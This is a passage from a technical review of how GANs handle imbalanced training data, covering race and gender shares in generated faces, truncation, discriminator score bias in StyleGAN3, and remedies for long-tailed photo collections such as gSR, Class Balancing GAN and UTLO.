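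A larger sample shows a smaller fall in the female share. Jain and colleagues ran Microsoft's commercial face classifier on 5,000 images per source, and it labelled 16.5% of the real faces female, compared with 11.8% of DCGAN's and 14.8% of ProGAN's. They call the ProGAN fall significant, but their p-value for it is 0.09. DCGAN's female share was therefore a bit under a third lower than that of the real faces by this count, and two-thirds lower by the workers' votes. The two results are compatible, because the workers' sample had only 50 real faces, which means the true feminine share could be anywhere between about 11% and 33%. The larger sample probably gives the better estimate of the size of the fall, provided the classifier works on DCGAN's blurry faces.

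There is no similar check for race. But the share of non-white faces is plausibly at least about 14% among the real faces and at most about 5% among DCGAN's, so DCGAN's loss of non-white faces is too large for the small sample to explain.

### The same GAN on coloured shapes

In a master's thesis from the same project, *A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias*, Jain (2020) tested DCGAN on pictures that can be sorted without judging race or gender. Each picture showed two computer-drawn objects, each with one of three shapes and one of three colours, for 81 possible combinations. All combinations were equally common in one dataset, while some were almost nine times as common as others in the second. Jain trained three DCGANs on each dataset and sorted 1,000 images from every run by hand.

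The skewed dataset produced a much larger mismatch between the training data and the output, and the missing combinations were the ones that were already rare. The skewed dataset was also larger, with 133,650 images compared with 80,028, so an overall shortage of data doesn't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that DCGAN amplifies imbalances, though the runs varied a lot. One of the three runs on skewed data never produced 45 of the 81 combinations, and a single combination made up over a fifth of its output. Even on the balanced data, the most frequent combination appeared almost eight times as often as the least frequent, so DCGAN can underproduce a class that isn't rare in the training data.

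### Turning celebrities into professors

Jain and colleagues also trained CycleGAN, which converts images from one collection to look like those in another. They used 16,500 celebrity photos from the CelebA dataset and 16,500 of the faculty headshots, then converted celebrity photos that had been left out of training. The converted faces tended to have lighter skin, more masculine features, glasses and smiles. The team showed examples of this but did not count how often it happened.

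Jain concedes in the thesis that this experiment can't distinguish amplifying from copying. Copying alone would produce much of the effect. More than 58% of the CelebA training set is female, according to *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023), compared with about 20% of the faculty photos. To match the faculty data exactly, CycleGAN would have to change at least 38 of every 100 celebrities from feminine to masculine, or about two-thirds of the women. Some of its other training objectives resist such changes, including one that requires the converted image to be convertible back. But its adversarial reward pushes toward the faculty's class shares even if the discriminator is ideal.

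### A newer GAN with controlled shares

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) set the imbalance themselves in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*. They drew three sets of 12,000 images from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photos with race labels, with Black and white faces in ratios of 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80. They trained a separate StyleGAN2-ADA on each set at 128 × 128 pixels. StyleGAN2 is a more advanced design than DCGAN or ProGAN. ADA (adaptive discriminator augmentation) randomly alters the images the discriminator receives so that it can't easily memorise a small training set. They also examined a model trained on FFHQ, a popular set of 70,000 Flickr face photos.

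Mechanical Turk workers labelled 1,000 generated faces from each model, with three workers per face. The shares below count only faces labelled Black or white.

| Training data | Black share in training | Black share in output, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% Black, 80% white | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| 50% Black, 50% white | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| 80% Black, 20% white | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| FFHQ | about 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |

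All four intervals include the training share, and in both of the 80/20 splits the minority was slightly more common than in training. The FFHQ result is less precise in relative terms. Its interval goes down to 4%, so a loss of about a quarter of the Black faces would have gone unnoticed.

Maluleke and colleagues left out every face that workers labelled "cannot determine" or "non-Black or non-white", which weakens their count. Judging by the widths of the intervals, this removed roughly a third of the images. The FairFace training sets contained only faces labelled Black or white, so many of the excluded images must have been badly drawn or ambiguous. Even if every excluded face belonged to the majority race, the minority's share would be about 14%, which is well below 20% but far from the almost complete loss with DCGAN.

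The mirrored ratios also protect against labelling bias. If workers excluded white faces more often than Black ones, for example, the white share would look too low in both the 80/20 and the 20/80 output. This could hide amplification where white faces are the majority but would exaggerate it where they are the minority.

### Truncation

The same study found a step after training that does amplify the imbalance. StyleGAN2 converts its random input into an intermediate list of numbers, w, and draws the face from that. Users can move each w toward the average, w̄, before drawing the face:

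w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄).

This is called truncation. With γ = 1 nothing changes, and with γ = 0 every image is the same average face. Values in between reduce variety but improve image quality, because the generator draws faces near the average more reliably than unusual ones.

A simplified example shows why this removes minorities. Suppose that one direction in w separates two groups of faces, that values along it are normally distributed, and that a 4% minority lies more than 1.75 standard deviations from the average. With γ = 0.5, every face moves halfway to the average, so only faces that started more than 3.5 standard deviations away stay past the boundary. These make up about 0.02% of the output. A 20% minority would drop to about 5%, while a 50/50 split would not change.

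The FFHQ model behaved similarly, with Black faces falling from 4% of its output to 0% at γ = 0.5. Maluleke and colleagues then used an automatic classifier to label 10,000 images at each truncation level, and found that the majority race's share grew with truncation, whichever race it was. The model trained on 80% Black faces, for example, produced an even larger Black majority as truncation increased.

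People still have a reason to use truncation, since workers who compared FFHQ faces preferred those at γ = 0.5 to untruncated ones 58.7% of the time. Someone who judges a GAN by its demo images may therefore conclude that training amplified an imbalance when it only copied it. The reward has no direct role here, because truncation doesn't change the trained generator. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports a similar effect in diffusion models, where sampling settings alone can change a model's bias.

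Truncation probably doesn't explain the faculty result, since Jain and colleagues do not report using it.

### Whether minority faces look worse

A generator can produce the right number of minority faces and still render them badly. To check for this, Jain and colleagues tested how far the workers agreed by varying the number of votes, from 1 to 15, that a face needed to receive a label. As the requirement rose, the shares of DCGAN faces labelled feminine and non-white dropped, while the shares labelled masculine and white stayed about the same. With ProGAN, only the non-white share dropped. The team concluded that each GAN rendered faces less convincingly in the groups whose shares dropped.

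Jain also considers another explanation, that workers labelled unclear faces white or male by default. Jain thinks this is unlikely because workers almost never chose "neither" or "can't tell", with at most four such votes for any image. But workers who defaulted to "male" wouldn't have chosen those options, so the low count doesn't rule out this explanation.

Maluleke and colleagues measured quality more directly. They showed workers two faces at a time, asked which was more likely to be fake, and used 54,000 of these comparisons to rank 3,000 generated faces. The top-ranked faces of each race came disproportionately from the model trained mostly on that race. Of the 25 highest-ranked white faces, 18 came from the model trained on 80% white faces, 7 from the balanced model and none from the model trained on 20%. Class shares alone would give about 13, 8 and 3. For Black faces, the corresponding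 numbers were 19 from the majority-Black model, 4 from the balanced model and 2 from the model trained on 20% Black faces. This advantage faded further down the ranking, and the 500 best white faces were divided among the models almost exactly in proportion to the class shares.

Workers also ranked white faces above Black ones overall, which may be due to the judges or the photographs. In a repeat of the test with real FairFace photos, workers still preferred the white face 55.2% of the time (±2.3 points). With generated faces, they preferred the white face in about 60% of mixed pairs from the 80%-white and balanced models, but in about 55% of those from the 80%-Black model, based on the raw counts in the supplement by Maluleke and colleagues. The white advantage was therefore about five points with real photos and about ten with generated faces, unless the training data were mostly Black.

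*Limitations of Face Image Generation* reports the same pattern with the sexes reversed. When a StyleGAN was trained on CelebA, where men are the minority, the most faithful faces it generated were mostly of women and the least faithful were mostly of men. This makes it less likely that male faces are just easier to generate. Both studies suggest that a minority can lose some image quality even if its share of the output is correct, though the effect looks modest in the newer GANs.

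### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect except the size of the minority.

| | Engineering faculty | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | DCGAN and ProGAN | StyleGAN2-ADA |
| Training images | 17,245 | 12,000 per model |
| Minority share | 20% feminine, 24% non-white | 20% Black or white |
| Resolution | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
| Images shown during training | about 0.9 million | 25 million |
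| Generated images judged | 150 per design | 1,000 per model |

A shortage of minority examples can't explain why the faculty study amplified the imbalance while the FairFace study preserved the shares. The faculty data contained roughly 3,400 feminine and 4,100 non-white faces, estimated from the labelled sample, while each imbalanced FairFace set had only 2,400 minority faces.

Labelling error is also a poor explanation for the largest effect. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) analyses how classifier mistakes distort estimates of class shares in generated images, and these errors can be serious when a class is rare. But if DCGAN had kept non-white faces at 24%, the workers would have had to mislabel about 94% of them. If they did so because the faces were unclear, the generator still failed to draw recognisable non-white faces.

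The architecture clearly matters, because DCGAN and ProGAN made the same number of training passes over the same photos, and ProGAN lost far fewer minority faces. "Architecture" here includes the training recipe, which also differs between the two.

The reason StyleGAN2-ADA did better still is much less clear. It trained on each image about 2,000 times, compared with 50 in the faculty study, so DCGAN might have recovered its missing classes with more training. Discriminator augmentation may have helped by preventing memorisation. The higher resolution may have made rare features easier to learn, or just easier for workers to recognise. Neither study varied any of these factors separately, so we can't separate their effects. A direct test would train DCGAN and StyleGAN2, with and without augmentation, on the same 80/20 data and count the classes at several points during training.

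In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained StyleGAN2-ADA on balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 faces. The generated faces stayed close to 50/50 Black and white at every size. With 300 or 700 training images, gender shares shifted toward men with FFHQ and toward women with FairFace, but they stayed close to balanced with larger sets. People aged 11 to 20 and over 60 were generated too rarely at every size, even though all age groups were equally common in training. Because the training sets were balanced, these results don't show whether StyleGAN2-ADA amplifies an imbalance, but they do show that a GAN can under-generate a class for reasons unrelated to its frequency.

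The choice of categories may matter too. The faculty study grouped everyone with non-white skin together, including people whose skin tone is close to the boundary, so a GAN that lightened all its faces slightly could move many into the white category. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, found a similar sensitivity in CelebA. For a large diffusion model, the average change between real and generated images was 0.71 percentage points for attributes with a clear dividing line, such as eyeglasses, but 3.25 points for those that vary by degree, such as smiling or looking young. The changes were largest where the labelling classifier's threshold fell among many borderline images.

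Zhang and colleagues also trained BigGAN on CelebA. Its attribute shares changed considerably more than the large diffusion model's, although the two scored about the same on image quality. So a GAN can produce good images and still get the shares wrong, and StyleGAN2-ADA's near-perfect copying may not extend to every modern GAN. But the study measured only the size of the changes, so we can't tell whether BigGAN made minorities rarer or more common.

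The evidence best supports the narrow conclusion that DCGAN amplified the imbalance, while StyleGAN2-ADA without truncation copied it to within a few points. Neither result shows that an unfair reward was responsible. The thesis suggests that the discriminator scores fake minority faces too highly because it trained on fewer minority faces and is worse at spotting fakes among them, which leaves the generator with too small a gradient to improve them. The usual worry is the opposite, that minority faces score too low. Neither study measured the discriminator's scores, but *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) did for a later StyleGAN.

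## What a face discriminator scores highly

StyleGAN3 has a redesigned generator but the same kind of discriminator as its predecessor, StyleGAN2. NVIDIA released a version trained on FFHQ, a set of Flickr photos in which about 5.5% of the faces are Black. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues fed photographs to this version's discriminator and compared its scores for different groups of people. They concluded that it is biased against Black faces, especially those of Black men, and that a biased discriminator will make its generator biased too. Their data support the first claim fairly well, but they did not test the second, and there are several reasons to doubt that it follows.

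### The extremes of the training set

Grissom and colleagues scored every photo in FFHQ and selected the 100 highest and the 100 lowest. They then asked 300 raters to categorise a random sample of these faces by perceived race. The raters labelled none of the top 100 "Black", and 72.4% of their labels for that group were "white" (the paper's conclusion gives 74%). For the bottom 100, the most common label was "Black", at 47.2%.

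A random sample of 100 FFHQ faces would include five or six Black faces on average, and fewer than 1% of such samples would include none. Black faces are more than eight times as common at the bottom as in FFHQ overall, and their absence from the top is unlikely to be chance. The white majority at the top is less surprising, because most FFHQ faces are white. *Self-Diagnosing GAN* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2021) labelled the dataset with face-recognition software and estimated that 59% of the faces are white.

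The 200 faces at the extremes are about 0.3% of the dataset, and extremes exaggerate differences between groups. If scores followed a normal curve with the same spread in every group, and the average for Black faces were 0.9 standard deviations below the average for other faces, about 47 of the bottom 100 would be Black and probably none of the top 100. That is a large gap, but a randomly chosen Black face would still outscore a randomly chosen other face about one time in four.

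### A thousand faces from Google

For the second study, the team collected new photographs by searching Google Images for Asian, Black and white men and women with long and short hair, then cropped each photo to the face. Online raters labelled each person's race and used 1-to-7 scales to rate traits such as skin tone, hair length and how African, Asian or European the face looked. The team dropped faces if fewer than two-thirds of the raters agreed on race. The set had 1,043 images, with at least 50 long-haired and 50 short-haired faces for each combination of race and gender.

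White men with short hair scored well above every other group. White men with long hair scored much lower, and the scores of Black men with long hair varied the most. Among women, race and hair length made little difference, except that Black women with long hair scored lower than those with short hair.

Grissom and colleagues also ran a regression to predict the scores from the ratings. Long hair and dark skin lowered the predicted score the most, while looking more European or more feminine raised it. Masculinity had roughly no effect, probably because the low scores of long-haired men offset the high scores of short-haired white men.

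The team analysed race and the colours of the photographs in separate regressions, so neither shows whether race matters once colour is held fixed. A third analysis combined them in a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the images into groups with similar scores, using a balanced sample of 300 faces. The tree split first on how red the image was. Ratings of race and skin tone entered only three or four splits down, where a branch holds about 20 to 40 images on average. Race may well have its own effect, but this is weak evidence for it, and colour looks like the stronger predictor.

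### Brightness and pink hair

In FFHQ, scores rise roughly linearly with luminance, a measure of brightness that weights an image's red, green and blue by 21%, 72% and 7%. The lowest-scoring images are all dark, and pink hair appears in many of the highest-scoring ones. In the colour regression, more red raised the predicted score strongly, more blue raised it somewhat, and more green lowered it. This fits the pink hair, because an image with more red and blue but less green is pinker.

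Very bright images and pink hair are both uncommon in FFHQ, so Grissom and colleagues argue that the discriminator's scores do not simply reflect what is common in its training data. They call this behaviour pathological. They are right that frequency in the data can't explain the scores, but an ideal discriminator doesn't reward frequency either. Its log-odds, log(p/q), compare the data (p) with the generator's output (q). If pink hair appeared in 0.1% of the photos and 0.02% of the generated faces, its ideal log-odds would be log 5, or about 1.6. They would be the same if pink hair were common but still five times as frequent in the photos as in the generated faces.

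The team expected short hair to lower scores because earlier research had found that StyleGAN's most typical output is a white woman. The same formula counts against this prediction, because in an ideal discriminator a face that is common in the output scores lower unless it is equally common in the data.

Applied to race, the formula implies that the generator makes too many Black faces. This is hard to believe, because *Self-Diagnosing GAN* found too few in the output of a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, and *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* found about the right number. Neither paper tested StyleGAN3, so over-production remains possible, but the low scores more likely come from some departure from the ideal.

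### How far real scores follow the ideal

Lee and colleagues tested whether a discriminator's scores can be used to identify what its generator leaves out. In a toy dataset of 25 equally common clusters, the discriminator gave the highest average log-odds to the clusters missing from the generator's output. They then trained a GAN on the CelebA celebrity photos and gave each photo a "discrepancy score", equal to its average log-odds over many training steps plus a multiple of how much they fluctuated.

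| CelebA trait | Share of training photos | Share of generated faces | Discrepancy score with the trait | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.94 | 2.22 |
| Moustache | 4.2% | 0.2% | 2.70 | 2.22 |
| Wearing a hat | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.65 | 2.16 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 3.3% | 2.78 | 2.20 |
| Pale skin | 4.3% | 0.3% | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The generator made too few faces with each of these rare traits, but the discriminator scored photos with them higher than other photos or, for pale skin, about the same. If the discriminator suppressed rare features by giving them low scores, we would expect these photos to score lower than the others.

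However, the scores don't reliably show the size of the shortfall. The generator underproduces moustaches by a factor of about 26 and hats by a factor of only about 2, so by the ideal formula moustaches should have far higher log-odds, but hats score higher in the table. This is partly because the fluctuation term accounts for most of the discrepancy score. The measured shares of these traits in the generated images may also be too low. Lee and colleagues counted traits with classifiers that were over 95% accurate, but a classifier that never detected a moustache would be right about 96% of the time on CelebA.

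Lee and colleagues also found that the log-odds of individual photos, and their ranking, kept changing late in training. Grissom and colleagues scored their photos with one saved copy of StyleGAN3's discriminator. Averaging over many photos removes the noise in individual scores, but not a shift that affects a whole group at once. In two of Lee and colleagues' toy datasets with a 90/10 split, for example, the minority's log-odds fluctuated more than the majority's. A copy saved a little earlier or later might therefore show a smaller or even reversed gap between Black and white faces. Scoring the same photos with several copies would be an easy way to find out.

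### Overfitting and shortcuts

A discriminator can also give a photo a high score because it has memorised it. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ subsets of different sizes. As training went on, the scores of real and generated images drifted apart on either side of zero, and real photos that the discriminator had not trained on began to score like generated ones. This happened sooner with smaller subsets. StyleGAN3 trained on the whole of FFHQ, so its overfitting was probably milder, but some of the variation in the first study may still reflect which photos the discriminator had memorised. The Google photos avoid that problem but have another, because they are tightly cropped and the discriminator never trained on faces cropped that way.

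Karras and colleagues also noticed that the gradients overfitted discriminators passed to the generator became very simple and depended on only a handful of features, which left the generator free to produce images that otherwise made no sense. Such features resemble shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that happens to go with the right label in most training examples, so a classifier can use it in place of the features that define the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a classifier fits the majority of its examples with the shortcut, its loss on them is nearly flat, so little gradient remains for learning better features. The classifier then memorises the minority of examples where the shortcut fails.

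GAN discriminators can use many shortcuts. *Object Discovery with a Copy-Pasting GAN* (2019) trained a generator to cut objects out of one image and paste them into another, and had to stop the discriminator from just detecting artefacts along the cut edges. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) warns that discriminators can rely on artefacts that people can't see.

For StyleGAN3, the shortcut could be colour. If the generator's faces were at some point slightly darker or greener than real photos, the discriminator could reduce its errors by scoring dark or greenish images as fake. Real photos of dark-skinned people would then score low too. Class imbalance would contribute indirectly, because a colour rule that fails mainly on Black faces causes few errors when only 5.5% of the real faces are Black. The same rule would cause many more errors in a training set that was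 80% Black.

A colour shortcut shouldn't last long in a GAN, though. A generator can easily change the overall tint of an image, so it would make its faces lighter and pinker until the discriminator had to relearn what real skin looks like. If the preference did persist, generated faces should have lighter skin than the training photos, which researchers could measure directly.

### Photographs and generated faces

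Both studies scored photographs, but a generator is rewarded only for its own images. A low score for real Black faces could mean that the discriminator scores all Black faces too low, real and generated, or that it is worse at spotting fakes among them, as Jain suggested. These would have opposite effects on the generator. If Jain is right, real white faces might score +3 and generated ones −3, while real Black faces score +1 and generated ones −1. Photos of Black people would then score lower than photos of white people, as in StyleGAN3, but the generator would get a higher reward for a Black face than for a white one. Scoring generated faces would show which explanation is right.

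The size of the scores is also puzzling. Suppose a discriminator is ideal except for a constant error of −a in the log-odds it assigns to Black faces, and the generator's reward is the log-odds. The generator's best response is to multiply the odds of producing a Black face by exp(−a). In Lee and colleagues' test, the software classified 4.8% of FFHQ faces and 3.0% of StyleGAN2's as Black. An error of only 0.49 would be enough to cause that drop.

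The scores in Grissom and colleagues' plots run from about zero to over 200. If these were log-odds and a gap of just 10 between Black and white faces had persisted through training, it would have cut the odds of a Black face by a factor of 22,000. StyleGAN2, which was trained with the same kind of discriminator on the same photos, still produces Black faces, so gaps this large probably didn't guide StyleGAN3's generator for long. The discriminator may have been far too confident about photographs in particular. Or the pixel values may have been scaled differently than in training, which could inflate the scores and strengthen their link with brightness. Anyone repeating the study should check the pixel scale first.

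### The missing experiment

Showing that the scores cause under-generation would require changing the scores while keeping everything else the same. One way is to train pairs of GANs on the same photos from the same starting weights. In one GAN of each pair, the training program would regularly estimate how much of the generator's reward depends on skin tone and subtract that part. If the scores were suppressing Black faces, the corrected GAN should produce more of them than the other. Doubling the skin-tone effect instead of removing it should produce fewer Black faces.

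The pairs would also need the same image order and the same random inputs. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) found that GANs lost almost no modes when training contained no randomness, which suggests that randomness in training can cause under-generation even when the objective is unbiased.

Maluleke and colleagues trained GANs on sets with 20%, 50% and 80% Black faces, and comparing how their discriminators score faces would show whether class frequency explains the scores. If it does, the discriminator trained on 20% Black faces should score white faces higher, and the one trained on 80% should score Black faces higher. If colour explains the scores regardless of frequency, all three should score light faces higher.

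No published study appears to have changed the scores in this way. The closest is Lee and colleagues' remedy, which, after ordinary training, trains the generator's discriminator more often on photos with high discrepancy scores. It then discards some generated images to bring the output back toward the original data distribution. On CelebA, this raised the share of generated faces with hats from 2.3% to 3.6%. On FFHQ, it raised the share of Indian faces from 0.8% to 1.2% but left Black faces at 3.0%.

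If StyleGAN2's discriminator gives photos of Black people low scores, showing them more often would have done little to raise the program's scores, which would explain the lack of improvement. But Lee and colleagues do not report FFHQ scores by race, and discarding images at the end could have removed a gain. They also ran each version only twice.

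## Long-tailed photo collections: what oversampling and reweighting change

In a long-tailed photo collection, a few classes have many photos and most have few. Wildlife photos are a typical case, because people photograph common species far more often than rare ones. The two standard remedies are oversampling, which shows the rare classes more often during training, and reweighting, which makes errors on them count more. In theory, either one can remove the effect of class shares from a learned reward. Neither adds new photos, though, and in real collections the shortage of rare-class photos is usually a bigger problem than the unequal shares.

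### The effect on an ideal classifier

Changing the class shares within the positives changes an ideal classifier's ranking of items, because the log-odds include the term log w_k, where w_k is the share of class k. Changing only the ratio of positives to negatives does not affect the ranking. If a developer resamples positives that are 95% dogs and 5% otters to 50/50, the otters' log-odds rise by log(0.50/0.05), or 2.30, and the dogs' fall by log(0.95/0.50), or 0.64. Together these shifts remove the 2.94 gap that the unequal shares had created.

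In the ideal case, reweighting has the same effect as oversampling. Multiplying the loss on real images of class k by c_k changes the ideal discriminator from p/(p + q) to c_k p/(c_k p + q), as if the class appeared c_k times as often.

The two remedies differ more in practice. Suppose 1% of the photos show otters, the rest show dogs, and each batch has 64 photos. To balance the classes by reweighting, each otter photo needs a weight of 50 and each dog photo a weight of about 0.5. Many batches contain no otters, and in a batch with exactly one, that photo accounts for 61% of the total weight on real images. Oversampling instead puts about 32 otter photos in every batch, which makes training steadier.

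Training an unconditional GAN on the 50/50 mix pushes it toward producing 50% otters, because the generator learns to match the mix of photos used to train the discriminator. To restore the original shares, a developer can keep every generated dog and one in 19 otters, discarding about 47% of the output. In a conditional GAN, developers usually balance the requested classes along with the photos. The real and generated shares then match, as they can without oversampling, so oversampling changes only how much training the two networks get on each class.

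### More practice on the same photos

In *Improving GANs for Long-Tailed Data through Group Spectral Regularization* (2022), Rangwani, Jaswani and colleagues trained GANs on reduced versions of CIFAR-10. In the most extreme version, the largest class had 5,000 photos and the smallest had five. With their batch size of 64, ordinary sampling would draw a photo from the smallest class about once every 29 batches. Sampling all ten classes equally would draw an average of 6.4 photos from that class per batch, so each of the five would appear more than once per batch on average. The discriminator could then easily memorise all five, which would push the generator to copy them.

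*Instance-Conditioned GAN* (2021) reports a larger test of balanced sampling with BigGAN on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet. The table gives FID separately for classes with many, a medium number of, and few training photos.

| Sampling during training | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original class shares | 28.8 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Square root of the class shares | 30.9 | 33.3 | 49.5 |
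| Equal class shares | 62.2 | 59.7 | 74.7 |

With square-root sampling, a class with 100 times as many photos appears only 10 times as often. Even this milder form of balancing did not help the rare classes, and full balancing made their results much worse. The paper's hypothesis is that the discriminator overfitted to the repeated photos. This doesn't easily explain why results for the common classes also got worse, since balancing repeated their photos less often. The networks may have trained too little on the common classes, or overfitting on the rare classes may have damaged parts of the networks that all classes share.

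In Huang and Jafari's blood-cell experiment, by contrast, requesting each class equally often and changing the training loss together improved results for the rare classes. Even the rarest class had 106 images, which may have been enough for additional training on them to help.

*Omni-GAN* (2020) tracked overfitting on balanced CIFAR data. Image quality peaked after the discriminator had processed about 15 million real images, counting repeats, and training later collapsed as the discriminator overfitted. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, prevented the collapse even though the discriminator still overfitted, so memorisation doesn't always ruin a GAN.

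Class labels can worsen the effects of a shortage of photos. *Collapse by Conditioning* (2022) found that conditional GANs collapsed on small datasets, while unconditional GANs trained on the same number of images did well. The collapse began very early in training, which is hard to explain by gradual memorisation. The paper's solution is to start training without labels and introduce them gradually.

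Rangwani and colleagues also found problems in the generator. They trained BigGAN and a smaller conditional GAN, SNGAN, with two methods that protect the discriminator from overfitting: random alterations to the images and a penalty that keeps its scores from drifting apart. Both models still collapsed to a single pattern for some of the rare classes. As each class collapsed, the spectral norm of the generator's parameters for that class jumped suddenly. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector.) They found nothing unusual in the discriminator's weights, although this doesn't rule out memorisation.

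Their remedy, group spectral regularisation (gSR), penalises large spectral norms in these class-specific parameters. The penalty is a form of reweighting because it is stronger for classes with fewer photos. Compared with a class of 5,000 photos, it is about 2.5 times as strong for a class of 50 and about 20 times as strong for a class of five. The table shows the overall FID for SNGAN when the smallest class had 50 photos.

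| Remedy | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7 |
| Discriminator protection only | 30.6 |
| gSR only | 27.9 |
| Both | 18.6 |

Protecting the discriminator barely helped on its own but helped a lot when combined with gSR, which suggests that both networks contribute to the failure. The remedy was less effective when the smallest class had fewer photos. For BigGAN, it reduced the average within-class FID from 58 to 43 when that class had 50 photos, but only from 109 to 99 when it had five.

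### Class Balancing GAN

Class Balancing GAN leaves the training photos in their original proportions and uses a separate classifier to correct the generator. Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, describes the method, which first appeared in 2021. The classifier trains first, usually on the same long-tailed photos, and learns to name the class in an image. During GAN training, it then labels the generated images so that the training program can keep a running count for each class:

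new count = (1 − α) × old count + β × images of the class in the last cycle.

Rangwani sets α to 0.5 and usually makes a cycle 2,000 training steps, so the influence of older images halves with every cycle. The program scales the counts to add up to one, which gives each class a recent share N_k. It then adds a penalty to the generator's loss:

Σ_k p̂_k log p̂_k / N_k,

where p̂_k is the classifier's average probability for class k over the current batch. Dividing by N_k gives the most weight to classes that the generator has recently neglected. The penalty alone is lowest when p̂_k = exp(cN_k − 1), with the constant c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are ten classes, and one of them has recently made up 1% of the output while each of the others has made up 11%. The penalty then pushes the generator toward 32% for the neglected class and 7.6% for each of the others.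 As the class recovers, these targets move back toward 10% each.

The discriminator has the opposite effect because it still trains on the original class shares and scores overproduced classes lower. The generator's output is therefore a compromise between the two.

On iNaturalist-2019, a collection of about 260,000 photos of 1,010 species, the method lowered the FID from 13.03 to 9.01. Rangwani also measured the KL divergence between the mix of generated species and an even mix, and found that it fell from 1.33 to 0.60. If these figures are in nats, the output was about as varied as an even mix of 550 species, up from 270. Some of the improvement in FID may come from this more even mix rather than better images, because the real photos used for comparison were also balanced by species.

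These results are now dated. In 2022, Rangwani and colleagues reported an FID of 6.87 on iNaturalist-2019 for BigGAN with the same discriminator protection as before, and 6.36 with gSR added. The earlier method also did not always beat an ordinary conditional GAN. On CIFAR-10, when the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, it had an FID of 32.9, compared with 48.1 for the conditional GAN. At a ratio of 10, the conditional GAN did better, at 26.1 compared with 30.5.

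The method depends on a classifier that can recognise the rare classes. Rangwani tested this by training a GAN on CIFAR-10, at an imbalance ratio of 10, with progressively worse classifiers. Results changed little as long as the classifier recognised at least 60% of real images from the rarest class, and were still decent at 20%. Training diverged when it recognised none. The test weakened only the classifier, and the GAN still had about 500 photos of the rarest class. With only five photos, both the classifier and the GAN would have too little to learn from.

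A few labels per class may be enough if the classifier has already been trained on another large dataset. With five labelled CIFAR-10 photos per class, the FID was 33.3, almost the same as with full labels, although the class shares were less even.

The pre-trained classifier is also a frozen reward, which a generator could exploit. When Rangwani used it to reward each image for matching a requested class, as in ACGAN, the generator collapsed on iNaturalist, with an FID of 42.28. The balancing penalty probably avoids this because it depends on the average over a batch and doesn't reward each image for being an easily recognised example of its class.

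### Finding neglected photos without labels

Self-Diagnosing GAN needs neither labels nor a separate classifier, because it takes its sampling weights from the discriminator. Lee and colleagues train the GAN normally for the first 80% of the run. Near the end of this period, they record the discriminator's log-odds for every training photo once every 100 steps. They compute each photo's discrepancy score from the average and fluctuation of its last 50 recorded values. For the rest of the run, they sample photos in proportion to their scores, with the highest-scoring photos at most 50 times as likely to appear as the lowest-scoring ones.

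Rare features tend to cause more fluctuation because few photos constrain how the discriminator weighs them, so training can change that weight more easily.

A second discriminator trains on ordinary random samples throughout the final phase. Its estimates of p/q determine which generated images are discarded at the end. The generator trains more on neglected photos, but in the ideal case this does not change the final class shares. Class Balancing GAN instead aims to make the shares equal.

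For SNGAN on CIFAR-10, the full method lowered the FID from 26.9 to 19.7, while discarding images without resampling lowered it only to 24.5. For StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, the FID fell from 14.1 to 11.9. Lee and colleagues also mixed red digits with a small share of green ones. When 1% were green, only their method, of those tested, generated green digits. At 10%, the standard GAN already generated them, and the improvement was small.

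Results for rare traits in CelebA were weaker. The share of generated faces that were bald rose from 0.68% to 0.84%, and the share with moustaches rose from 0.16% to 0.23%. Both traits were still far less common than in the photos.

The score also doesn't distinguish between photos from neglected groups and photos that are just unusual. CIFAR-10 has no rare classes, yet many of its highest-scoring photos had odd backgrounds or shapes. Extra training on such photos may explain why quality fell slightly on CelebA. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, fell from 0.68 to 0.64, while recall, the share of real images that resemble generated ones, rose from 0.44 to 0.48.

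### Sharing features between classes

UTLO (unconditional training at lower resolutions), a method from 2024, lets rare classes use features learned from common ones. Generators such as StyleGAN2 start with a tiny, coarse version of an image and build it into a detailed one. At 8 × 8 pixels, a rare animal and a common one can look much alike, because little is visible beyond the background and the animal's position and pose. The differences between species mostly appear at higher resolutions.

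UTLO therefore withholds the class label from the generator's early layers, up to 8 × 8 pixels. The discriminator scores the small image without a label, so the early layers learn from every photo in the collection. The later layers receive the label and add the details of the requested class, and an ordinary conditional discriminator scores the result.

The UTLO paper compares its method with others on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100, and on AnimalFaces-LT, an unbalanced collection of animal faces. All the models used StyleGAN2-ADA. The few-shot FID in the table covers only the classes with few training photos.

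| Model | CIFAR-10: FID | CIFAR-10: few-shot FID | AnimalFaces: FID | AnimalFaces: few-shot FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | not reported | not reported | 39.4 | 104.1 |
| Conditional | 9.0 | 24.2 | 51.4 | 87.1 |
| With gSR | 8.4 | 24.3 | 39.2 | 67.2 |
| With NoisyTwins | 7.1 | 14.1 | 29.4 | 50.2 |
| With UTLO | 6.8 | 13.4 | 26.2 | 48.4 |

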